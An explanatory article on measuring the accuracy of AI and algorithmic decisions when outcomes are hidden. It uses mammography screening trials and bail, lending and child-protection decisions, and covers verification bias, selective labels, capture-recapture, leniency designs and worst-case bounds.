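### One AI, three sensitivities

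Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months. The table, calculated from their published percentages, shows how the AI's sensitivity changes as later cancers are counted. The last column shows the share of cancers that the screening programme diagnosed at the original screen.

| Cancers counted | Total | Flagged by the AI | AI's sensitivity | Programme's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
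| Found at the original screen | 876 | 800 | 91.3% | 100% |
| Those plus interval cancers | 1,212 | 884 | 72.9% | 72.3% |
| Those plus cancers found at the next screen | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% | 43.8% |

The AI's verdicts are the same in every row, but the AI looks worse than the programme in the first row, about equal in the second and better in the third.

In the first row, the programme can't score below 100%, because only the cancers it found count. The AI can at best match that score, and it gets no credit for finding a cancer that the human readers missed. The 91.3% is still useful because it measures the share of currently diagnosed cancers that the AI would also have flagged.

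The third row distorts the comparison in the AI's favour. The AI gets credit for flagging any woman who later developed cancer, even if it marked healthy tissue, while the programme gets credit only for cancers it diagnosed. The AI flagged 282 of the 1,125 later cancers. Luck explains only a small part of that result, because random flags at the AI's false alarm rate of 5.7% of healthy women would have hit about 64. But at the two services that recorded where each cancer was, the AI's sensitivity was 61% counting any flag and 55% counting only cancers it had marked in the right place. It is fairer to compare the AI with the first human reader, whose sensitivity was 43.7% over the same 39 months, because any recall counts for both.

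The 54.1% also understates skill, because an unknown number of the later cancers were invisible or didn't yet exist. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists looking back at 119 Swiss interval cancers saw no sign of cancer in 69% of the mammograms. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports no sign in 41% of 46 cancers and only minimal signs in another 41%. Reviewers who know that a woman had cancer have to judge which faint marks a colleague should have noticed, so there may be no true sensitivity for "visible" cancers.

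Kelly and colleagues had to adjust even the 39-month count because local databases had missed some interval cancers. They added known cases until each service reached its nationally recorded rate. They also replaced most women who hadn't returned for another screen, which excluded many who attend irregularly.

Specificity hardly depends on how long one waits for outcomes. It rose only from 94.1% with the short definition to 94.3% with the long one, because moving 282 women from "false alarm" to "cancer" makes little difference among 114,000.

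### Women whom nobody tests

Researchers have to wait to find out which normal-looking mammograms missed a cancer, because doctors don't biopsy those women. If a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination, counting only the people examined gives a wrong estimate of the test's accuracy. Statisticians call this verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives an example with 500 people. Scans look abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Counting only the people who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60). But if those people are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so sensitivity is 57%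 and specificity is 91%.

This correction assumes that the missing biopsies are "missing at random". As Alonzo explains, that means the chance of verification depends only on things the researchers observed. The correction would fail if doctors had chosen the 40 because of unrecorded lumps. It also relies heavily on the five cancers in people with normal scans. Allowing for chance alone, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 38% to 80%, and the paper concludes that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* extends the approach to pairs of readers under the either-positive and both-positive rules, but relies on the same assumption.

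Double reading is a harder case, because women whom both readers clear get no further test unless they develop symptoms. In the running example with shared errors, the human finds 80 of 100 cancers, the AI finds 85, and both miss 9. If those nine were never found, researchers would count only 91 cancers. They would put the human's sensitivity at 88%, the AI's at 93%, and the either-positive pair's at 100%. This is how Lehnen and colleagues got 100% for their three readers.

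This bias grows as two readers share more errors. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* (Glueck, Lamb and colleagues, 2009) shows that it can even reverse the ranking of two tests compared by AUC. A test that sends more women for biopsy uncovers more of the cancers it scored highly, and those cancers then make up much of the sample researchers use to compare the tests.

### Comparing two readers without counting every cancer

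The missing cancers inflate both readers' sensitivities by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still correct. The AI found 85 cancers and the human found 80, so the AI was 1.06 times as sensitive whether there were 91, 100 or 150 cancers in all. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, show that the ratio of false alarm rates is also correct if doctors verify every positive from either test. They compare two tests by the number of extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

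In the running example, the AI raises 792 false alarms and the human 495, so the AI finds 5 more cancers but raises 297 more false alarms, about 59 for each extra cancer. A programme that considers a missed cancer as bad as 40 false alarms should therefore prefer the human, and it can work this out without knowing either reader's sensitivity. The figure of 59 applies only at this prevalence, and would be about 119 if cancer were half as common.

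Programmes with arbitration don't meet the condition that doctors verify every positive. In ScreenTrustCAD, for example, the consensus group sent home most of the women whom only one reader had flagged, and dismissed the AI's flags more often than a radiologist's. The counts of cancers found therefore depend on the group's decisions as well as each reader's flags. If the AI's dismissed flags included more cancers than the radiologists' did, the AI was a better reader than the counts suggest.

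A randomised trial can estimate the same ratio by giving each woman one test and dividing the number of cancers found in one arm by the number found in the other. This works only if the arms are the same size and cancer is equally common in both. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) discusses a cervical screening trial that may not have met this condition. More women withdrew from the arm where a clinician took the sample than from the arm where women took their own, and women who avoid screening tend to be at higher risk.

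They solve this by giving the second test to everybody who is positive on the first. In the running example with independent errors, the AI flags 68 of the 80 cancers the human found, or 85%, and the human flags 68 of the 85 the AI found, or 80%. Dividing 85% by 80% gives 1.06 again, and neither percentage depends on how many cancers there were in each arm. Mammography trials probably need this less, because the women have the same X-ray in every arm and few object to the AI. De Vries and colleagues report that 93 of 17,421 women in Aberdeen opted out.

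### Estimating the cancers that both readers missed

Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, offers an estimate of the total. If the AI's 85 cancers are a fair sample of all cancers and the human found 68 of them, the human finds 80% of cancers in general. Since the human found 80, there must be 100 altogether:

Total = (found by the human × found by the AI) / found by both = 80 × 85 / 68 = 100

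At least one reader found 97 of these, so both missed three.

The calculation works only if the readers' errors are independent. If shared errors raise the number of cancers both readers find from 68 to 74, the formula gives a total of about 92. Together the readers found 91, so they appear to have missed one cancer when they missed nine. Shared errors therefore increase the number of missed cancers while lowering the estimate of that number.

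The error can be large in real data. In the Korean study by Kwon and colleagues, the formula predicts between four and five cancers missed by both the radiologist and the AI, but follow-up found 26. For the pairs of human readers in England studied by Quinn and colleagues, it predicts 34, but follow-up found 2,925. Many of those cancers weren't visible at the original screen. This explains part of the error, because the overlap between readers' findings can't be used to estimate how many cancers don't show up on a mammogram, however many people read it.

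Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, found that screening data often violate the independence assumption. Their estimators allow the two tests to be associated, provided the association is the same among people with and without the disease. In the running example, assuming equal odds ratios raises the estimated number of cancers missed by both readers from one to about five, still well short of nine. Mammography also seems to violate this weaker assumption. In all three datasets that Mastrianni and colleagues examined, radiologists and AI agreed more closely on cancers than on healthy cases.

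A third source of cases can show whether the first two are related. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason. In screening, a cancer registry or an ultrasound would be more useful as the third source than another person reading the same image. Scanning a random sample of the women whom both readers cleared would be the most direct check, but in the running example only about one in 970 of them has cancer, so finding ten cancers would take nearly 10,000 scans.

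### What a programme can measure while it waits

| When available | Measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Recall rate, arbitration rate | Almost any change in missed cancers |
| Three months | Detection rate, share of recalls with cancer | Cancers in women sent home, overdiagnosis |
| Two to three years | Interval cancers | Slow-growing cancers, small changes in the rate |
| Next screen | Number and stage of cancers found | Effect on deaths |
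| Ten years or more | Deaths from breast cancer | Effect of newer software |

The London services used the recall rate to correct their thresholds after two weeks, but a low rate is not necessarily good. AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* describes an analysis of more than five million NHS screening episodes in which lower recall rates were associated with more interval cancers. Elizabeth Burnside, who led the analysis, suggests that programmes consider setting a minimum recall rate.

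The arbitration rate measures how often the readers disagree. If readers can see the AI's result, the rate may fall because they have started to defer to the AI, and the fall would look like an improvement.

The share of recalls with cancer can mislead in a similar way. In the running example with independent errors, the both-positive rule raises this share from 14% to 63% but finds 12 fewer cancers than the human alone. A programme should therefore never judge an AI by this share without also looking at the detection rate.

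The detection rate also depends on how long women are followed. Kelly and colleagues report a rate of 9.33 per 1,000 women for their AI, but this includes women whose cancers were found up to 39 months later. If only cancers found at the original screen are counted, the AI flagged 6.9 per 1,000 and the programme found 7.6. A service that ran the AI silently would see a rate of about 6.9 at three months.

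Detection can also rise when a service gets worse. According to *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)*, staff shortages in the Netherlands lengthened the gap between screens from 24 months towards 32. Detection rose from 6.9 to 7.9 per 1,000, with no change in recalls, because cancers had longer to grow between screens.

Even a false alarm can take years to confirm. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* studied healthy women who had received high scores from an AI. To be sure they were healthy, the study required two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

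### When finding more cancers doesn't help

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman gets surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy and drugs, for no benefit. If an AI finds more cancers, the detection rate doesn't show whether the extra ones are dangerous cancers found earlier, harmless ones, or a mixture.

A screening method that detects more cancers may not reduce interval cancers. The STREAM paper notes that several studies of three-dimensional mammography (tomosynthesis) found higher detection but no effect on interval cancers. However, few studies reported interval cancers, and they covered only women's first examination with the new method, so a benefit may still appear.

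Tumour type gives some early evidence about overdiagnosis. Kelly and colleagues classed as high-risk 93% of the cancers that only the human and AI pair would have flagged. But they put every invasive cancer in that class, including slow-growing ones, so the figure doesn't rule out substantial overdiagnosis.

A better test is to keep counting cancers in both arms of a trial after screening. If the AI only brings diagnoses forward, the other arm should catch up as the same cancers cause symptoms or appear at the next screen. If the AI arm still has more cancers, some of the extra ones were overdiagnosed or were growing so slowly that they would have taken many more years to appear. EDITH could make this comparison because it will follow women for four years after their screening episode closes, according to the University of Warwick's *Early Detection using Information Technology in Health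 (EDITH)*.

EDITH's result may still be unclear. One extra cancer per 1,000 women would add about 220 cancers to one of its arms. At the rate in Kelly and colleagues' data, each arm would have about 3,800 cancers over 39 months, and chance alone could make the totals differ by about 170 in either direction, so the trial might only just detect the excess even if all 220 were overdiagnosed. STREAM will instead use a computer model of how breast cancers grow, subtracting the number of cancers diagnosed in a simulated population without screening from the number diagnosed with screening. This avoids a huge trial, but the answer depends on the model's assumptions about tumour growth.

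### How many women a trial needs

Interval cancers are better evidence of benefit than detection, but they are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal arms needs roughly this many women in each:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the interval cancer rate with ordinary reading and p₂ is the rate with AI. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer* (2026) gives these rates in MASAI as 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000. For p₁, the table uses the MASAI rate of 1.76 and the English rate of about 3 per 1,000, which is higher mainly because England screens only every three years.

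| Fall in interval cancers | Women per arm, at 1.76 per 1,000 | Women per arm, at 3 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| 15% | 370,000 | 220,000 |
| 10% | 850,000 | 500,000 |

MASAI aimed to test whether AI made interval cancers much more common. Its roughly 53,000 women per arm were enough for that, but far too few to confirm a 12% fall. EDITH, with about 220,000 per arm, could detect a fall of around 15%, though the fall would need to be slightly larger once the analysis allows for similarities among women screened on the same day. EDITH's ISRCTN entry lists interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen among the trial's secondary outcomes.

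A 15% fall in interval cancers would be impressive. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* reports a reduction of 15% to 20% when British services moved from one X-ray view of each breast to two. Kelly and colleagues' AI marked the right spot in only about 15% of interval cancers, which suggests that AI could achieve a similar reduction at most. In the London arbitration study, though, the AI arm recalled only four more of the 136 women with interval cancers than the human arm did, a difference of 3%. Detecting an effect that small would take nearly six million women in each arm, which is more than five years of screening for the whole of England.

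A trial can enrol fewer women if it counts more kinds of bad outcome. STREAM combines interval cancers with advanced cancers found at the second screen, which together affect about 3.6 women per 1,000. It needs 17,275 women in the tomosynthesis group and five times as many in the comparison group, but it could reliably detect only a fall of 36% or more in the combined rate.

Counting advanced cancers is still a substitute for counting deaths. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* reports that late-stage diagnoses don't track deaths equally well in all cancers. But measuring deaths takes a very large trial, even when one arm gets no screening. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* describes a British trial of 160,921 women, which had a 73% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths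 after ten years. Changing one of two readers would presumably have a much smaller effect than introducing screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, notes that mortality results are still pending for every AI trial.

### Silent running, paired studies and randomised trials

In silent running, the AI reads new mammograms but nobody acts on its verdicts. Silent running can't harm anyone, and it quickly reveals unsuitable thresholds and technical faults. It doesn't show whether the AI's extra flags are right, because the service never investigates them. It also doesn't show how readers and arbiters will behave once the AI's verdicts affect decisions.

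The Aberdeen study went further, because readers reviewed the AI's extra flags after routine double reading and could recall the women. Among 10,889 women, routine screening found 106 cancers and the extra review led to the detection of another 11. Because of a coding error in an old computer system, the AI never received images from 29% of the women. De Vries and colleagues found that these women had similar recall and detection rates to the others, so the loss probably didn't bias the results. The AI also couldn't read about 10% of the mammograms it did receive.

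In a fully paired study, the person and the AI both read every mammogram, and a positive from either can lead to recall. This is the most efficient way to compare two readers' sensitivities. In the running example with shared errors, the AI alone catches a cancer in 11 of every 10,000 women, and the person alone in 6. If doctors investigated every positive, about 53,000 women would be enough to show that the AI is more sensitive. A randomised trial that gave each woman one reader would have to distinguish 8.5 detected cancers per 1,000 women from 8.0, and would need about 520,000 women in each arm. Most of the difference in sample size arises because the trial's two arms will contain different numbers of cancers by chance, whereas paired readers see the same women. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) gives formulas for planning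 paired studies, including those in which doctors verify only the positives.

A paired study can't measure each reader's effect on interval cancers, however. If the AI flags a cancer that the human missed and the woman is treated, nobody can observe the interval cancer that she would have had under human reading. Measuring this effect requires separate groups of women, and randomising them is the best protection against other differences between the groups. STREAM isn't randomised and takes its comparison group from other screening units, so differences between the units could affect its results.

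The three designs work best in sequence. A service can use silent running to set the threshold and a paired study to check that the AI finds cancers people miss, and then join a randomised trial to learn whether this helps women. The drawback is that EDITH's final results can't arrive before the end of 2031, when its AI systems will probably be several versions out of date. Keeping the trial's mammograms and outcomes would at least let researchers compare a new version's outputs with those of the version the trial tested.

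### Estimating accuracy without the truth

Some statistical methods are designed to estimate accuracy without waiting for outcomes. A latent class model treats each woman's true condition as unknown and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often the readers agree.

Two readers are not enough for this. Their verdicts can form four patterns, whose counts give three independent numbers once the total is fixed, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities). Three readers give seven numbers for seven unknowns, so the model has a solution if their errors are independent, but no numbers are left to test that assumption.

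Verifying the positives helps. *On the estimation of disease prevalence by latent class models*, by Chu, Zhou and colleagues, applies these models to two tests when doctors verify only people with at least one positive result. This provides six independent numbers, but there are seven unknowns if the tests' errors can be correlated among both sick and healthy people. Researchers then have to add an assumption that the data can't check. Böhning and Patilea's assumption that the tests are equally associated in both groups would be enough, though it doesn't seem to fit mammography.

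The model can also use the wrong definition of cancer, because it infers who has cancer only from the readers' agreement. Suppose again that 8 of the 100 cancers are invisible, so every reader misses them. The women with these cancers get the same verdicts as most healthy women, so the model will classify them as healthy. It will estimate the human's sensitivity at about 87% instead of 80%, and the AI's at 92% instead of 85%. Adding more readers of the same mammograms won't correct this.

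Confidence-based estimation uses the AI's own probabilities. If an AI gives each of 1,000 women a 2% chance of cancer and its probabilities are accurate, about 20 of them have cancer. We can therefore estimate the AI's sensitivity on the day of the screen by adding up the probabilities of the women it flagged and dividing by the total for all the women screened.

In the running example, the AI flags 877 women with an average cancer probability of 9.7%, which gives 85 expected cancers. It clears 9,123 women with an average probability of 0.16%, which gives 15 expected missed cancers, so the estimated sensitivity is 85%. If the AI instead gave the cleared women an average of 0.05%, the expected number of missed cancers would fall to about five and the estimated sensitivity would rise to 95%. An error of about a tenth of a percentage point would leave two-thirds of the missed cancers out of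 the estimate.

New equipment could easily cause an error of that size. When cancers on the Philips machines in Switzerland got unusually low scores, this method would have counted many of the women who had them as healthy, so it might have shown fewer cancers when it should have shown more missed ones. A programme can check the probabilities for the women it recalls against their diagnoses within three months, but it has to wait for interval cancers to check the probabilities for the women it sent home.

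## Judging the system when the decision hides the outcome

When two readers miss a cancer, the woman will usually develop symptoms eventually, so a screening service that waits long enough learns about many of its mistakes. But a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have turned up for the hearing. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they can observe them only for cases decided one way. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias in medicine as a closely related problem.

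### A thousand bail cases

Suppose a judge and an algorithm each assess the same 1,000 defendants. Each would release 700 of them, but only the judge's decision determines who is released. The figures are invented.

| Judge | Algorithm | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Release | 600 | 60 |
| Released | Detain | 100 | 30 |
| Detained | Release | 100 | Unknown |
| Detained | Detain | 200 | Unknown |

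The judge and the algorithm disagree about 200 people, but researchers can score only half of these disagreements. In the second row, the algorithm would have prevented 30 missed hearings but also detained 70 people who turned up. In the third row, nobody knows who was right. If the algorithm had made the decisions, between 60 and 160 defendants would have missed court, compared with 90 under the judge. The algorithm would have led to fewer missed hearings only if fewer than 30 of the 100 people in the third row would have failed to appear.

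Filling the gap with the rate from the first row assumes that the judge knows nothing useful that the algorithm doesn't, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. Among the people whom both would release, 10% missed court. If the same rate applied to the 100 people in the gap, 10 of them would have missed court, for a total of 70 under the algorithm and 90 under the judge. According to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac made this kind of assumption when they simulated a sentencing tool in Virginia, and acknowledged it as a limitation. But the judge may have detained these 100 people because of something missing from the record, such as a remark about leaving the state. If 40 of them would have missed court, the algorithm's total would be 100, and the judge's decisions would be better.

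### Lending, fraud and child protection

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer approved an applicant whom the AI would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. If the officer refused someone whom the AI would have approved, there was no repayment to check. Fraud blocking is similar, because once a bank stops a payment, it can't observe whether the customer would later have reported it as fraud. Some customers complain about a blocked payment, which helps, but many will just pay another way.

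In child protection, the stricter decision reveals the outcome, as a recall does in breast screening, whereas in bail and lending the more lenient decision reveals it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some child protection outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for families that staff decide to investigate.

Retraining a model on such data can make its mistakes permanent. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rates seasonal workers as high-risk, so the lender refuses them all. The next model learns from past loans, none of which went to seasonal workers, so nothing in the data corrects the error. If the model had wrongly rated them as safe, a run of defaults would have exposed the mistake. Over several rounds of retraining, errors that make the lender too strict will therefore tend to outlast those that make it too generous.

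A few approvals may not solve this. If officers lend only to seasonal workers with large savings, and the records don't include savings, the next model will learn that seasonal workers nearly always repay. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that such a model predicts the outcome only for the kind of person a human has already selected. The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to rare approvals, but it works only if every kind of applicant has a reasonable chance of approval. They argue that this condition is unrealistic when the people selecting the cases are trying to predict the same outcome as the model.

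But retraining can also reverse earlier prejudice instead of reinforcing it, as Rambachan and Roth show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020). In one of their examples, police learn whether people are carrying contraband only when they search them. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches will find contraband, and a model trained on the results may rate that group as less risky than it is.

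### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. A lenient judge's records therefore show what happens to people whom a strict judge would have detained. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use this in a method called contraction:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released.
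2. Rank them by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Remove the riskiest until the share released matches a stricter judge's.
4. Count the failures among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter judge's.

Suppose two judges each get 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient one releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict one releases 700, of whom 90 miss court. The algorithm removes the 200 riskiest people from the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known because they were released. If 65 of those 200 missed court, the remaining 700 include 70 who did, 20 fewer than under the strict judge.

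The result reflects the lenient judge's decisions as well as the algorithm's, because the judge detained 100 people before the algorithm ranked the rest, and the algorithm might have released some of those 100. The method also can't test any policy that releases more than 90% of people.

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains that comparing judges requires cases to be assigned at random and each judge to affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. A lenient judge who also orders electronic monitoring would break the second condition, because the monitoring might bring people back to court. Most courts also have many judges with a limited number of cases each, so a judge's measured leniency is partly luck. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator designed to avoid the resulting bias.

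Many studies also use the difference between judges to estimate how risky the borderline defendants are. In the example, the lenient judge released 200 more people and had 45 more missed hearings, which gives an estimated risk of 22.5%. This assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, a condition known as monotonicity. If the strict judge would instead release 50 people whom the lenient judge would detain, the lenient judge's extra releases number 250. The risk among those 250 is 18% if none of the 50 would miss court, or 26% if 20 of them would.

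*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* argues that even a weaker, average form of this condition fails in some plausible circumstances. It fails if the evidence judges see is equally informative about risky and safe defendants, and judges don't start with a strong presumption either way. A legal presumption in favour of release might therefore make these studies more reliable.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known estimates of this kind. In its simulation, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detained up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. Stricter judges detained extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. Judges also released people with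 a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with 48%. They seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and detaining low-risk people accused of something serious.

These figures are the upper end of a simulation's results, and no court followed the algorithm. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to try several assumptions about what would have happened if they had been released. Judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed hearings. The law in this court limited them to considering narrow risks, and the gains remained when the researchers looked at violent crime and racial disparities, but nobody can observe a judge's aims directly.

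*Man and machine* describes Rambachan's reanalysis of the same data, which assumed less about those aims. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement, but the effect of replacing all their decisions depended on what one wanted the courts to achieve. The evidence that judges make avoidable errors is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

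### Worst-case bounds

Without random assignment, researchers can still calculate the best and worst possible results. For the first table, they can count each missed hearing, and each needless detention of somebody who would have turned up, as one error. In the second row, following the algorithm would avoid 30 missed hearings but add 70 needless detentions, for 40 more errors overall. In the third row, it would at best avoid 100 needless detentions and at worst add 100 missed hearings. The algorithm therefore makes between 60 fewer and 140 more errors than the judge.

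That range is too wide to be useful, but it requires no assumptions about the missing outcomes. Its width is twice the number of people in the third row, so bounds are useful only if the judge rarely detains people the algorithm would release.

A researcher can narrow the range with a weaker assumption than the shortcut above. Suppose the people in the third row would miss court between one and three times as often as those in the first row. Their risk is then between 10% and 30%, and the algorithm makes between zero and 40 fewer errors. Anyone who accepts the limit of three can conclude that the algorithm is no worse, but that conclusion no longer follows if the true figure could be four. People who disagree can then argue about that one number, which is easier than arguing about a hidden assumption.

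*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that newer statistical methods face the same limit. If judges may have used information missing from the records, its method gives only a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that the records explain who was released and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

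### Approving a random share of refusals

An institution can obtain some of the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the cases it would normally refuse. Suppose a lender would refuse 2,000 applicants a year, but gives loans to 100 of them chosen at random. If ten default, the default rate among all 2,000 would probably have been between 5% and 18%. If one default loses the lender as much as four repaid loans earn, lending breaks even at a default rate of 20%, so lending to the whole group would probably have been profitable.

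Approving some refused applicants at random gives each of them a known chance of approval, which the usual correction for selective labels needs. A computer has to make the selection, because loan officers would pick the applicants who looked safest. The staff who collect repayments also shouldn't know which loans were approved at random, in case they treat those borrowers differently. The lender can save money by approving a larger share of applicants near the threshold and a smaller share of those least likely to repay, as long as it weights the results to account for the different approval rates.

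The lender mostly risks its own money, although a default can also hurt the borrower. A bank can run a similar test on suspected fraud by letting through a random share of small payments and refunding any customer who loses money. Such a test is harder to justify for bail, because a released defendant benefits but may commit a violent crime against someone who never agreed to take part.

A court could reduce the danger by excluding violent charges and releasing only people about whom the judge and the algorithm disagree. It would then learn nothing about the excluded cases and little about the others. If it released 20 of the 100 people in the third row and four missed court, the true rate of missed appearances could be from about 6% to 44%. The algorithm does better than the judge only if that rate is below 30%, which falls within the range, so the court would need several years of cases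 or would have to pool its cases with other courts.

In child protection, the equivalent is to investigate a random share of the calls that staff would normally close. This intrudes on families who would otherwise be left alone, but it might find children in danger. Closing a random share of the calls that staff consider serious would be indefensible and would reveal little, since the agency learns most by investigating.

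### Randomising the advice

Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues used randomisation while leaving the decision to the judge. Their study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (latest version in *PNAS*, September 2025), took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges at first hearings choose between a signature bond, which releases people without payment, and cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation for one of the two.

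Randomising the advice reveals more than one might expect. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases in each group, treating cash bail as detention for simplicity:

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 600 | 610 |
| Released, new offence | 150 | 130 |
| Detained | 250 | 260 |

Because assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. With AI, ten more of these people were released, so ten fewer must have been detained. The AI therefore prevented 20 offences and ten needless detentions, or 30 errors in all. The difference in needless detentions between the groups is known, although the total in each group is not.

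D’Amour shows that this amounts to a simple formula:

Change in cost = (1 + w) × change in offences − w × change in releases

Here w is the weight given to a needless detention relative to an offence, the same as 1/R in the earlier threshold calculations. With equal weights, the example gives 2 × (−20) − (−10) = −30. An institution that already tracks its release and failure rates can do this calculation without collecting new data, provided it randomises who gets the advice.

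The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so the judge shouldn't tell them their score. It also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change the judge's decisions in others. This is less certain, because a judge might learn from the scores and apply that knowledge to cases without them, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce this risk.

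No case was decided by the PSA alone, so its performance can only be bounded. The 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the number of cases in which the judge and the PSA agreed and disagreed.

| Judge | PSA | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
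| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Only the missing outcomes in the third row matter. In the group where judges did not see the PSA, 9.4% of cases are in that row. If both kinds of error count equally, using that group alone would give a range about 19 percentage points wide for the difference in error rates. Judges who saw the PSA gave signature bonds to more of the people it would have released, so more of the outcomes are known in their cases. Using both groups narrows the range to 15 points at most.

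The PSA made little difference to the judges' accuracy. Judges who saw it agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but the researchers found no significant change in the total error rate, in new offences or in needless cash bail. The best rule they found was to show the PSA only for people with high scores on every kind of risk, which would have lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

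The PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judges did. Without the PSA, judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and imposed cash bail on 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Even if none of the 89 would have offended, the PSA would have caused fewer needless cash bails only if at least 107 of the 195 went on to offend. That is 55%, which is unlikely given that the overall rate of new offences was 25%.

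Overall, the judges were clearly better than the PSA only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new offence. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. The paper's summary, that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance", is therefore a bit too strong for people who consider a new offence the worse error.

The PSA also used a stricter threshold. It recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases in the first group, while the judges imposed it in 25%. A stricter threshold will produce more needless cash bail even if the PSA ranks people as well as the judges. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, and most of their judges did worse than the algorithm. The two findings may therefore be compatible, because judges could have chosen a better threshold in one place and ranked people less well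 in the other.

The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same inputs as the PSA, and it too was harsher than the judges. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, or about what a model could do with the full case file. The PSA results are also provisional. They cover about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

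### When the observed outcome is the wrong one

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show who was arrested. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that people who behave the same way may face different chances of arrest depending on where they live.

Suppose 1,000 released defendants live in each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 in each commit a new offence. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. An algorithm that uses neighbourhood to predict rearrest will rate the first group as twice as risky. It will look well calibrated on rearrests, and adding neighbourhood will seem to improve it, although the two groups are equally likely to offend. A judge who ignores neighbourhood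 will appear to make mistakes.

*Man and machine* recommends putting more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing. But this measure does not distinguish people who forgot the date from people who fled.

In child protection, a second referral often serves as a sign that the agency was wrong to close a case. But a referral means only that somebody reported the family, and families who regularly use schools, clinics and welfare offices come into contact with more people who might report them. If abuse goes unnoticed after the agency closes a case, the decision to close it counts as a success. Foster placement is a more serious outcome, but agency staff and courts decide on it, so a model that predicts placement is partly predicting their decisions.

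The agency's help can also change the outcome. If an investigation leads to support that keeps a child safe, the lack of later harm makes the original decision look like a false alarm. *Ground(less) Truth* argues that many predictive models wrongly ignore such effects. An agency that retrained its model on these cases could withhold help from the families who benefit most from it.

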